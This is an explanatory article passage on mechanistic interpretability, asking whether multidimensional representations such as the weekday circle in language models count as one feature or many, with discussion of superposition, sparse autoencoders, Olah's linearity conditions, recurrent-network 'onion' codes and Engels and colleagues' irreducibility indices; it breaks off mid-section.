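# Whether a multidimensional representation in a neural network counts as one feature or many

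## What is a feature, and why does a circle of weekdays make the word hard to apply?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Its basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as whether a sentence is a question or whether it mentions cats. Researchers have usually assumed that each feature corresponds to a single direction in the network's internal state space, so that one could in principle count a network's features. Language models, however, arrange the days of the week around a circle, which does not fit along one direction. Researchers disagree on whether such a shape is one feature, a handful or a continuum. The disagreement is partly about how models work and partly about what "feature" should mean.

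### Activations, directions and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. A vector with *d* entries is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the activation space. In current models, *d* is typically in the thousands.

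In some layers each entry of the vector is the output of a single unit, or neuron, but trying to find out what each neuron stands for mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) explains that if many neurons together encode each piece of information, the object to study is the whole vector and the space it belongs to.

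A direction in that space is an arrow of length one starting from the origin. The projection of an activation vector onto a direction measures how far the vector reaches along it. To compute the projection, one multiplies matching entries and adds the results (the dot product). In a two-dimensional space, the projection of the activation (3, 4) onto the direction (1, 0) is 3, and its projection onto (0.6, 0.8) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If the second direction stood for "mentions cats", the 5 would measure how strongly the model represents cats at this token. Researchers call a direction they use to read activations in this way a linear probe. They can also write with a direction, by adding a multiple of it to the activation and observing how the model's output changes.

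### The one-direction hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis turns this picture into a general claim about what activations are made of. In the notation of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the activation vector f(x) for a text x is a sum of strengths times directions:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

Each aᵢ is a fixed direction, and each zᵢ(x) is a number giving the strength of feature i in text x. For example, in a newspaper headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, the features for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, England and a decisive victory all have positive strengths. The features for cats and algebraic geometry have strength zero, as do nearly all others. The total number of features *m* is far larger than *d*, but only a small number are active in any one text, which researchers call sparsity.

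*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known early statement of the idea and splits it into two parts. The first is decomposability, which means that an activation can be described in terms of features that make sense independently of one another. The second is linearity, which means that each feature has a direction and that features occurring together add up. The paper cites an old result on word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". It also argues that because most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction. The feature itself, such as whether a text is about tennis, can still be an arbitrarily complicated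 function of the words, because only the last stage has to be linear.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that all or the vast majority are. The weekday circle is compatible with the weak version, but whether the strong version holds depends on how many such shapes there are.

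All this leaves open what may count as a feature in the first place, and Elhage and colleagues were frank that they had no satisfactory definition. They considered three:

- Any function of the input. This lets in too much, since "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat".
- Any property that humans can understand. This lets in too little, because a network that predicts protein folding may pick up on chemical structure that nobody has yet described.
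- Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with this one in mind, while conceding that it is slightly circular.

They also remarked, anticipating much of the later argument about circles, that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) returns to the broad option and defines a feature as a function from texts to numbers, which can exist independently of any model. This definition is clean, but it makes features one-dimensional by definition, because the function returns one number per text.

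### Superposition

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with *d*. In superposition, a model uses these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between the features.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as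 a pentagon.

Features in the regular pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a probe along either neighbour's direction reads 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. Probes along the two remaining directions read −0.81. The network removes the negative readings with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and a small negative offset can remove the 0.31s. This method fails when many features are active together, because their interference adds up, so superposition depends on sparsity.

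Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a layer needs to represent *m* features when at most *k* are active at a time. If the next layer has to read each feature with a dot product, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and nearly that many are necessary. Allowing non-linear decoding reduces the number to the order of k log(m/k). Both figures grow only logarithmically with *m*, so a few thousand dimensions can in principle hold a vast number of features.

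### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

Superposition hides the features from anyone who inspects the axes one by one. The standard tool for recovering them is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant offset, the dᵢ are learned directions called dictionary elements, and the fᵢ(x) are strengths that cannot be negative. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes the strengths: for each dictionary element it takes the dot product of the activation with a learned reading vector, adds an offset and applies a ReLU. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds everything up. Training pushes down the squared error of the reconstruction together with a penalty on the sum of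 the strengths. The penalty makes it expensive to use many elements at once, so the autoencoder settles on a large dictionary from which it draws only a few entries for each activation.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activation vectors. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 elements, and they examined one with 4,096 in detail. Because the researcher chooses the size, it does not by itself show how many features the model has. The one-direction hypothesis is also built into the format, since every element is a single direction with a single strength, whatever the shape of the thing the model represents.

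Researchers want a complete list of features for practical reasons. Bricken and colleagues point out that the volume of a model's activation space grows exponentially with its dimension, so nobody can examine it region by region, and researchers have to break it into parts that can be understood separately. They could then monitor a model for a particular feature, or change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening one. Elhage and colleagues hope that enumerating every feature would also let researchers make claims about all of them, for instance that no feature connected with deception takes part in a given piece of the model's computation, and catch problems that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers need to agree on what counts as one feature before they can make claims about all of them.

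### Seven days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekdays arranged in order around a circle in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In an idealised version, the days are numbered from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, and day k lies at the angle 2πk/7 on a circle of radius 1, so its coordinates are (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

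| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

No single axis puts these points in calendar order. Along the first coordinate, Tuesday coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Along the second, the order from the top is Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday. Tilting the axis still mixes days from the two halves of the circle, because the projection rises along one half and falls along the other. On the circle, moving to the next day is always a turn of 51.4 degrees. A model could instead store the days on a straight line, at strengths 1 to 7, but Sunday would then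 be as far as possible from Monday, and moving to the next day would mean adding one, with an exception at the end of the week.

Although no single direction can represent the whole week, one direction can still detect a given day. The projection onto Monday's direction is 1.00 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the rest. An encoder entry that takes this projection and subtracts 0.7 gives 0.3 on Mondays and, after the ReLU, zero on every other day. The same method works for the other six days, each with its own direction.

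The weekday circle also resembles the pentagon from the superposition experiment, since both arrange points as a regular polygon in a plane. But the pentagon represents five unrelated features that had to share two dimensions, so their order is arbitrary, while adjacent points on the weekday circle are consecutive days. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the theory of superposition does not explain this kind of structure.

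### One, two or three dimensions

People who argue about the circle often use "dimension" for different things. The intrinsic dimension of a shape is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because the angle alone fixes the position. The subspace that contains the circle has dimension 2, because a circle fits in a plane but not on a line. Both numbers are much smaller than the dimension of the surrounding activation space, which is in the thousands. When Engels and colleagues deny that a feature is one-dimensional, they are referring to the dimension of the containing subspace.

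The strength of the weekday signal adds to both the intrinsic dimension and the dimension of the subspace. In GPT-2 the weekday circle shows up most clearly in the second and third principal components (perpendicular axes, ranked by how much the data vary along them). The first component is what Engels and colleagues call an "intensity" direction, and it appears in the plots as the radius of the circle. A stronger weekday signal lies further from the centre of the circle and also further along the first component. In an idealised version, day k at strength r sits at (r cos 2πk/7, r sin 2πk/7, r), which is a point on a cone with its tip at zero. The cone's surface has intrinsic dimension 2, for the day and the strength, and needs a 3-dimensional subspace.

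Calling the shape a curve adds a complication, because seven separate points have, strictly speaking, intrinsic dimension zero. In the plots by Engels and colleagues, the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. Calling the shape a circle assumes that an activation between the corners would mean something.

### Four ways to count

The seven points themselves do not fix the count. Each of the following descriptions reproduces them exactly.

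One reading treats the circle as a single feature, the variable "day of the week", which the network represents in a plane. This requires a broader definition of a feature than the original formula allows, because the feature's value may be a pair of numbers. Engels and colleagues define features in this broader way.

One can instead count the circle as two features, its cosine and sine coordinates. Each is a function from texts to numbers and has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of the two directions, each scaled by its number, so the original formula holds exactly. A sparse autoencoder would need four entries, one for each half of each axis, because its strengths cannot be negative. Neither coordinate matches an everyday concept; the cosine, for example, is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The choice of axes is also arbitrary, since any other perpendicular pair in the plane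 would work as well.

A list of seven day features also satisfies the formula, with seven directions that happen to lie in a plane. On a Tuesday, the Tuesday feature has strength 1 and the other six have strength 0. The autoencoder's penalty for this description is 1, lower than the 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40 for the two-coordinate version of Tuesday. Each feature on the list also has a name that anyone would recognise. But the list leaves out the order of the days, which is Mendel's point.

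The last answer is that there are infinitely many features. Chris Olah points out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that every point on such a shape defines a ray from the origin, and that moving outward along the ray changes the strength but not the meaning. Each ray therefore behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, and the whole shape is something like an "infinite, continuous collection" of them. Midnight on Tuesday could have its own ray, between Tuesday's and Wednesday's.

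## Can a feature fill a subspace and still be linear?

To say that a model stores each feature as a direction is to claim both that a feature is one-dimensional, varying only in strength, and that features behave linearly, adding and scaling as vectors do. Chris Olah separated these claims in Anthropic's July 2024 research update, after the work on weekday circles had persuaded him that his team's earlier wording was unclear. He keeps only the second, calling a representation linear if its features add and scale properly, however many dimensions each occupies.

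He chose the second claim because more depends on it. Most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features turn out to need two or three dimensions. But if features do not add and scale, researchers have to go "back to the drawing board", since even basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights, would be open again. The extension was also overdue, since Elhage and colleagues had promised an appendix on multidimensional features in 2022 and never published it.

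### Composition as addition

Olah's first condition is that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their contributions. To keep those contributions separate, he asks that each feature's manifold be orthogonal to the others, or almost orthogonal if the model uses superposition.

Suppose a model represented the time of the week on one circle and the time of the year on another, both with radius 1 and in the same plane. A text set a quarter of the way through the week and halfway through the year would give (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1). A text set halfway through the week and a quarter of the way through the year would give the same point, so no later layer could distinguish the two texts. If the circles lay in separate planes, the texts would have the coordinates (0, 1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 1), and projecting onto either plane would recover the corresponding time.

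Orthogonality is sufficient for this but, as Olah notes, not strictly necessary. Garg and colleagues work out what is necessary for one-dimensional features that the next layer reads with dot products. They distinguish the vector along which a model writes a feature from the probe that reads it. For example, if a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, a text with strength 2 for cat and 3 for happy has the activation (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) reads 5 − 3 = 2 for cat, and the probe (0, 1) reads 3 for happy. Both readings are exact because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's writing vector.

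Garg and colleagues prove that a model can even write all its features along nearly parallel directions and still read them separately, but this requires long vectors. When both the writing vectors and the probes have lengths close to 1, different features must again lie along nearly orthogonal directions. Long probes also amplify noise, so it is reasonable to expect near-orthogonality in practice, although it doesn't follow from addition alone.

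Points on a single manifold can't all be orthogonal, because neighbouring points on a continuous curve are nearly parallel. On the idealised weekday circle, the probe for Monday outputs 0.62 when the day is Tuesday. Olah therefore considers a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but he isn't confident about how to formalise it or whether it belongs in the definition. He suspects that models bend manifolds into more dimensions than the shape needs to keep nearby points distinguishable.

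In the idealised week, for example, each day could have two further coordinates, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, which go round twice while the original pair goes round once. After rescaling to length 1, the overlap between neighbouring days falls from 0.62 to 0.20. Adding a third pair, cos 3θ and sin 3θ, and rescaling again makes the overlap between any two days −0.17, so all seven are equally far apart and the distances no longer reflect the calendar order. A plot of the first two coordinates would still show a clean circle. Olah warns that it is tempting in such a case to dismiss the remaining components as noise, when they may be essential to the geometry.

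### Intensity as scaling

The second condition is that moving along a ray from the origin can change a feature's intensity but not its meaning. Shrinking all the rays together contracts the whole manifold to zero, or to a constant offset if a bias has moved the zero point. The meaning can change only with direction, through movement at right angles to the ray.

If a vector's length represents a feature's intensity, a model cannot also represent each number n as n times a fixed direction a. The number 3 would be 3a and the number 6 would be 6a, but a 3 represented at twice the usual intensity would also be 6a. A later layer that receives 6a could not distinguish the two cases. If the numbers are instead placed on a circle, the angle can represent the value and the length can represent the intensity.

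Engels and colleagues tested the weekday circle for this in Mistral 7B. They moved the activation to a grid of points in the plane, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day the model then gave in answer to a calendar question. They concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle.

A quantity that isn't cyclical can also meet the condition. A model could store n at the point (1, n), so that the numbers form a straight line that misses the origin. The number 3 then lies at an angle of 71.6 degrees and 6 at 80.5 degrees. Doubling the intensity of 3 gives (2, 6), whose second coordinate is still three times the first. A later layer can check whether the number exceeds 4, at any intensity, with one dot product that subtracts four times the first coordinate from the second. But the rays from the origin through the line fill part of a plane,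 so even an ordinary quantity needs two dimensions if its intensity can vary independently of its value.

This problem does not arise for many features, because they have no value separate from their strength. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of a feature's magnitude. For gradable properties such as weight or redness, magnitude tends to track how heavy or red the thing is. For entities and properties that do not come in degrees, magnitude is better understood as the strength of the representation, which is roughly how much evidence the text provides for the thing or how salient it is. Using a single direction causes a problem only when a model needs to represent both, for instance when there is weak evidence that something is very heavy.

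Large models seem to store numbers in the direction of the activation as well as its length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports neurons tuned to the size of a number in all 17 models it examined, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Some of these neurons respond more strongly to larger numbers, while others respond most to a number in the middle of the range and less on either side. The second kind occurs in every model, though it is rare or absent among the 30 best-tuned neurons in the Qwen family. If every neuron's response grew in proportion to the number, the activation would get longer without changing direction. When some responses rise while others fall, its direction changes too, as Olah's condition requires.

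The rays also explain why decades of evidence for directions are compatible with multidimensional features. Olah argues that a probe for Tuesdays looks for one fixed meaning, which is one ray, whether or not that ray belongs to a larger manifold. Successful probing and steering are therefore evidence that features add and scale, but provide little evidence about whether features are one-dimensional. None of the rays is privileged, however, so picking out seven of them as features requires some further reason, such as the names of the days. Olah leaves open whether a manifold might have a privileged basis, a small set of directions that describes it especially naturally.

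### The hypothesis with matrices in place of directions

Engels and colleagues turned the same idea into a formula, which they call the multidimensional superposition hypothesis. The activation x(t) for a text t is

x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + V₃f₃(t) + …

The older formula wrote each feature as a number times a direction. Here fᵢ(t) is a short list of numbers, and Vᵢ is a matrix with one column for each number. For the weekday circle, the list contains the cosine and sine of the angle, and the matrix's two columns span the circle's plane. When a feature is inactive, every number in its list is zero.

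The hypothesis requires far more features than the activation space has dimensions. The features must be sparse, and each must be low-dimensional and irreducible. A feature is irreducible, roughly, if no rotation splits it into independent parts or parts that never occur together. The matrices must also be pairwise δ-orthogonal for some small δ, which means that the dot product of any unit vector in one feature's subspace with any unit vector in another's lies between −δ and δ.

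Engels and colleagues call the new hypothesis stricter than the old one, even though it includes one-dimensional features as a special case. Any activation that fits the new formula also fits the old one, because one can split each matrix into perpendicular columns, just as one can count the weekday circle as two features. The reverse does not hold, because the old hypothesis does not limit how far the one-dimensional features depend on each other. It therefore permits a list in which the cosine and the sine appear as unrelated items, while the new one requires them to go into the same matrix.

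The hypothesis of Engels and colleagues is not quite the same as Olah's, because its formula does not represent intensity as scaling. The list fᵢ(t) can be any function of the text. Their example of a one-dimensional feature maps each integer token to its value, which puts 3 and 6 on the same ray. Their weekday representation, a cone with the intensity as its radius, does satisfy Olah's second condition, but their hypothesis does not require this.

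Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, which started a discussion among interpretability researchers about whether "non-linear" and "multidimensional" meant the same thing. They later changed "Linear" in the title to "One-Dimensionally Linear". In a footnote, they accept that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, though not a one-dimensional one.

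### How many subspaces fit

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the usual guarantee that an n-dimensional space has room for at least e^(cε²n) single directions with pairwise dot products no larger than ε, where c is a constant. If features occupy whole subspaces, we have to check whether there is still enough room.

Engels and colleagues answer this by construction. They take a long list of nearly orthogonal directions, cut it into groups, and let each group span a subspace. Two such subspaces can overlap more than any two of the original directions do, because the small overlaps can accumulate when one combines directions within a group. The directions therefore have to be closer to orthogonal at the start, which reduces how many there can be. If D is the largest number of dimensions that any feature needs, the construction yields at least

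(1/D) · e^(C(d/D²)δ²)

subspaces, where C is another constant. The number is still exponential in d, but D² divides the exponent. Suppose that δ is small and that there is room for e¹⁰⁰ directions, or about 10⁴³. For planes, the guarantee falls to half of e²⁵, about 36 billion. For three-dimensional subspaces it is a third of e¹¹·¹, about 22,000.

The upper bound they prove is e^(C(d−D)δ² log(1/δ)), which barely changes as D goes from 1 to 3 when d is in the thousands. The true number lies between the lower and upper bounds, and they acknowledge that the gap is exponentially large. They suggest that if the lower bound is reasonably tight, there is strong pressure on models to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

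The lower bound is probably far from tight, because the construction assumes that overlaps accumulate in the worst possible way. Choosing the planes at random gives a better bound. Two random directions overlap by more than δ with a probability of at most about 2e^(−dδ²/2), the same calculation that Garg and colleagues use for one-dimensional features. To check that two planes are nearly orthogonal, we only need to test a fixed grid of directions in each, and the size of the grid does not depend on d. So the exponent hardly changes from lines to planes, and the loss of capacity is much smaller than the lower bound allows. Outside interpretability, the general problem of arranging subspaces so that the closest two are as far apart as possible is known as Grassmannian packing, and *Grassmannian Packings in Neural Networks* (2019) lists applications in wireless communication and signal reconstruction.

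### A code that uses length for position

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) presents a counterexample even to the revised hypothesis. The paper studies recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep all the information they retain in a single state vector. Learned gates control how much of the state each new token overwrites. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. Networks with a 48-dimensional state repeated 95 per cent of the sequences without an error, and those with 128 dimensions or more repeated nearly all of them.

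Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To test this, they let an optimisation procedure choose any rotation of the state and any division of the rotated dimensions among the positions. They then replaced the dimensions assigned to some positions with their values from a different sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with the other sequence's symbols at those positions. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols and a code based on magnitude. The table gives the share of successful replacements.

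| State dimensions | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbours | Magnitude code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the small networks, the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. A simplified version has two symbols, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the three positions. The sequence "a b b" becomes (1, 0.11), and "b a b" becomes (0.1, 1.01). Whether b is in the second position depends on the first decimal place of the second coordinate, which no dot product can extract.

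The network outputs the sequence one symbol at a time, starting with the symbol that has the largest scale, because it dominates the state. The network then receives its own output as the next input and subtracts that symbol's contribution, which leaves the next symbol dominant. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation. Probes that removed one symbol after another could decode the whole sequence from the 64-dimensional state, but linear probes and small non-linear networks could not decode it all at once.

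The onion loosely satisfies the first of Olah's conditions, because the state is a sum of scaled symbol vectors. It completely violates the second, because making b stronger moves it to an earlier position instead of making it more intense in the same position. The onion's advantage is that it needs only 30 directions in a 64-dimensional space, whereas separate directions for every symbol in every position would require about 300.

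It is uncertain how far this result applies to language models. The larger networks stored positions in separate subspaces, as the linear hypothesis predicts. The magnitude-based replacement also worked on them, which Csordás and colleagues attribute to gates that still close in sequence, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion. They did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but they suspect that transformers could learn such codes too, because a transformer has to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small space. However, an onion allows retrieval only in order or in reverse order. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token and can look up any of them directly, so an onion would be less useful to it.

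Researchers have found no comparable code in a large model so far. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects published counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a direction, and the only onion it lists is the one in these recurrent networks. Its examples from larger language models are mostly circles and spirals, including a spiral for the periodic table in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A spiral that rises around a central axis can satisfy Olah's second condition, but a flat spiral that winds around the origin cannot, because points on successive turns lie on the same ray but represent different things.

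*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) contains a more direct check. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, could encode a token's position in the length of the vector they add to the activation. In the heads examined, the correlation between length and position was at most 0.31 in absolute value. Position instead followed a smooth curve in two dimensions. The check covers a handful of heads and one variable, so it is only weak evidence that encoding by length is rare.

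There is also an architectural reason to expect few of them. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* mentions the suggestion that this encourages models to rely on directions, which rescaling preserves. This argument is limited because rescaling divides the whole vector by one number. That removes the overall length but keeps the ratio between two contributions, and an onion stores positions in such ratios.

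### Can anything refute the revised hypothesis?

If a feature can occupy any subspace, we can make the formula true of every network. We treat the whole activation as a single feature and set the matrix V to the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. The formula then reduces to the activation equaling itself, so the onion satisfies it too.

Lee and colleagues make a related complaint about the weak version of the hypothesis, which says that some features are directions. Any counterexample can be dismissed as not being one of those features. They counted 447 papers in 2025 that used the term "linear representation hypothesis", up from 11 in 2023, and found that much of the literature uses the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. The hypothesis would not justify these tools if no evidence could count against it.

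Requiring features to be low-dimensional blocks the trivial solution and gives a rough measure of how informative a particular claim is. Any seven points fit in a six-dimensional subspace, so we would learn nothing about the arrangement of the weekdays by finding them in six dimensions, but finding them in two is informative because seven arbitrary points would not fit. However, "low-dimensional" has no sharp boundary, and Engels and colleagues concede that their measures of irreducibility give a "possibly subjective" degree rather than a yes-or-no answer.

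The onion experiment shows that a claim about subspaces can fail even when the researcher is free to choose the subspaces. Csordás and colleagues started from the linear hypothesis, searched over all rotations and divisions of the state, and got a success rate of about zero in the two smallest networks. The same search succeeded on small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, so the failure was not simply a weakness of the method. Calling the entire 64-dimensional state one feature would save the formula, but the individual symbols would then no longer be features, even though Csordás and colleagues could replace them one at a time.

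Lee and colleagues themselves offer the best general reply, which is to test one feature at a time. A researcher first chooses the model, the place in the model, the feature and the set of texts. To specify the feature, the researcher gives its correct value y for each text, a way of scoring errors and a tolerance. The model represents the feature linearly if, for some matrix W and offset b, Wx + b estimates y with an average error within the tolerance, where x is the activation at the chosen place. To test separately whether the model uses the representation, the researcher intervenes on it and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

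Models can fail this kind of test. Lee and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which a linear map took a country's representation to its capital's, but no linear map adequately took a company's representation to its chief executive's. The difference correlated with how often the two names appeared together in the training data.

Whether a feature looks linear also depends heavily on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which looked like evidence against linearity. Linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. Researchers redefined the feature after seeing the first result, but the new definition led to a new prediction that could have failed.

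The idealised week behaves in the same way. If y is the number of the day, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, the best linear readout from the circle assigns 3 to Monday and 5 to Sunday, so the week fails any strict tolerance. If y is the name of the day, a readout that picks the highest of seven scores identifies every day correctly. If y is the pair of cosine and sine, the fit is exact. Lee and colleagues' definition allows this pair because y may be a vector, even though their survey lists circles among the counterexamples to the strong one-direction claim. However, a researcher who chooses the pair as y has already decided to treat the two coordinates as one feature, and the test does not justify grouping them.

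## When is a multidimensional feature more than a bundle of smaller ones?

We can always treat two unrelated features as one two-dimensional feature by listing their strengths side by side. For example, the strengths of "cat" and "happy" in a text form a point in a plane, just as the cosine and sine of the weekday do. Engels and colleagues exclude such pairs by requiring every feature to be irreducible, a condition they define in exact statistical terms.

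### Splitting a feature by rotation

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" defines a feature as a function f that assigns a point in a space of one or more dimensions to every text in some subset of the possible texts. The feature is active on that subset. The weekday feature, for example, is active on texts that mention a day. If we draw a text t at random from the texts where the feature is active, f(t) is a random point with a probability distribution p.

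To look for a split, we may turn the cloud of points and shift it, but we may not stretch it:

R f(t) + c = (a, b)

Here R is a rotation matrix (reflections are also allowed), c is a fixed shift, a is the first few coordinates of the result and b is the rest. The feature is reducible if some choice of R and c gives the distribution one of two forms:

- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The two parts are independent, so knowing a is no help in guessing b.
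- Mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. The symbol δ(b) means that all the probability is at b = 0. On a share w of the texts the point lies exactly on a line (or, in more dimensions, a plane or its equivalent), and on the remaining texts it lies somewhere else.

Engels and colleagues give a place's latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature. Their example of a mixture is a dog's breed, if the model represents each breed along its own axis.

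In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, an earlier version of the same paper, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain why they need both conditions. If an object takes several dimensions to describe, its points should spread through the whole space. A concentration of points on one line suggests that the line is a separate, smaller feature. Latitude and longitude pass this check, because every place has both and the points fill a plane. But the two numbers are independent, so Engels and colleagues see no need to treat them as one feature.

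### Seasons, dog breeds and weekdays

Suppose a model places the four seasons at the corners of a square, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), and all four are equally common. The coordinates depend on each other, since a first coordinate of 1 means the second is 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each coordinate is always about 0.71 or −0.71. The first is positive in winter and spring, and the second is positive in spring and summer. Each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time, so the new coordinates are independent and the square is separable. By this definition the seasons are two binary features, even though they form a cycle like the weekdays.

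If three equally common dog breeds, beagle, boxer and poodle, are represented at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the points form an equilateral triangle in a plane. We rotate the triangle until the side between beagle and boxer is horizontal, then shift it so that this side is at height zero. Beagles and boxers then have b = 0, while poodles have b = 1.22. This is a mixture with w = 2/3. The vertical direction only distinguishes poodles from the other two breeds.

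The weekday heptagon is harder to split. The standard measure of dependence is the mutual information I(a; b), the average number of bits that we learn about b by finding out a. It is zero only if a and b are independent. On the idealised weekday circle, the sine is different for each of the seven days, so it determines the day and therefore also the cosine. The mutual information then equals the whole uncertainty in the cosine, which has one value on Mondays, with probability 1/7, and three other values with probability 2/7 each:

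(1/7) log₂ 7 + 3 · (2/7) log₂ (7/2) ≈ 1.95 bits

The mutual information is 1.95 bits whenever one of the axes passes through a day. At every other angle, each coordinate has a different value for each of the seven days, so each coordinate determines the other and the mutual information is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The minimum over all rotations is therefore 1.95 bits, and the heptagon is not separable.

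### Why the exact definition fails for separate points

However, the heptagon is a mixture if we apply Engels and colleagues' definition literally, though they do not make this argument. Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, 0.62. If b is the cosine minus 0.62, then b is zero on those two days and non-zero on the other five. The distribution has the form of a mixture with w = 2/7, so the weekday feature is reducible.

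The same argument shows that every multidimensional feature with finitely many values is reducible in this strict sense, because we can draw a line (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) that passes through one of the values and misses another. A continuous circle is not reducible in this sense, because a line meets it in at most two points, and their combined probability is zero.

If each day is a small smooth cloud instead of an exact point, no line has positive probability, so the heptagon is no longer a mixture. But the same noise stops the triangle of dog breeds from being a mixture. The exact condition therefore gives opposite answers for two sets of data that nobody could distinguish in practice, and it doesn't separate weekdays from dog breeds in either case.

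Read literally, the definition also permits no description of the ideal week if the whole plane is reducible. Irreducibility only excludes features that are too large. The cosine alone passes, because a one-dimensional feature has nothing to split. To exclude features that are too small, Engels and colleagues originally required all features to be mutually independent on the texts where they are active together. The conference version still describes the hypothesis this way but omits the requirement from the formal statement. The independence requirement prevents us from listing the cosine and the sine as two features. We cannot list the seven days as separate features either, because features have to be nearly orthogonal and neighbouring days overlap by 0.62.

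So the claim that the weekdays form one irreducible feature has to rest on a less strict test. Because noise and limited samples prevent real data from meeting the exact conditions, Engels and colleagues replace each condition with a number that measures how closely the data meet it.

### Two indices

The separability index is the smallest mutual information that any split can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

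The minimum is over all rotations and over how many coordinates go into a. A value near zero means the feature is close to separable. For example, if summer makes up 40 per cent of the mentions of seasons and the others 20 per cent each, the two binary features are no longer exactly independent, but the index is only 0.02 bits, so it is still reasonable to treat them as separate.

The ε-mixture index measures how many points can lie close to a single line:

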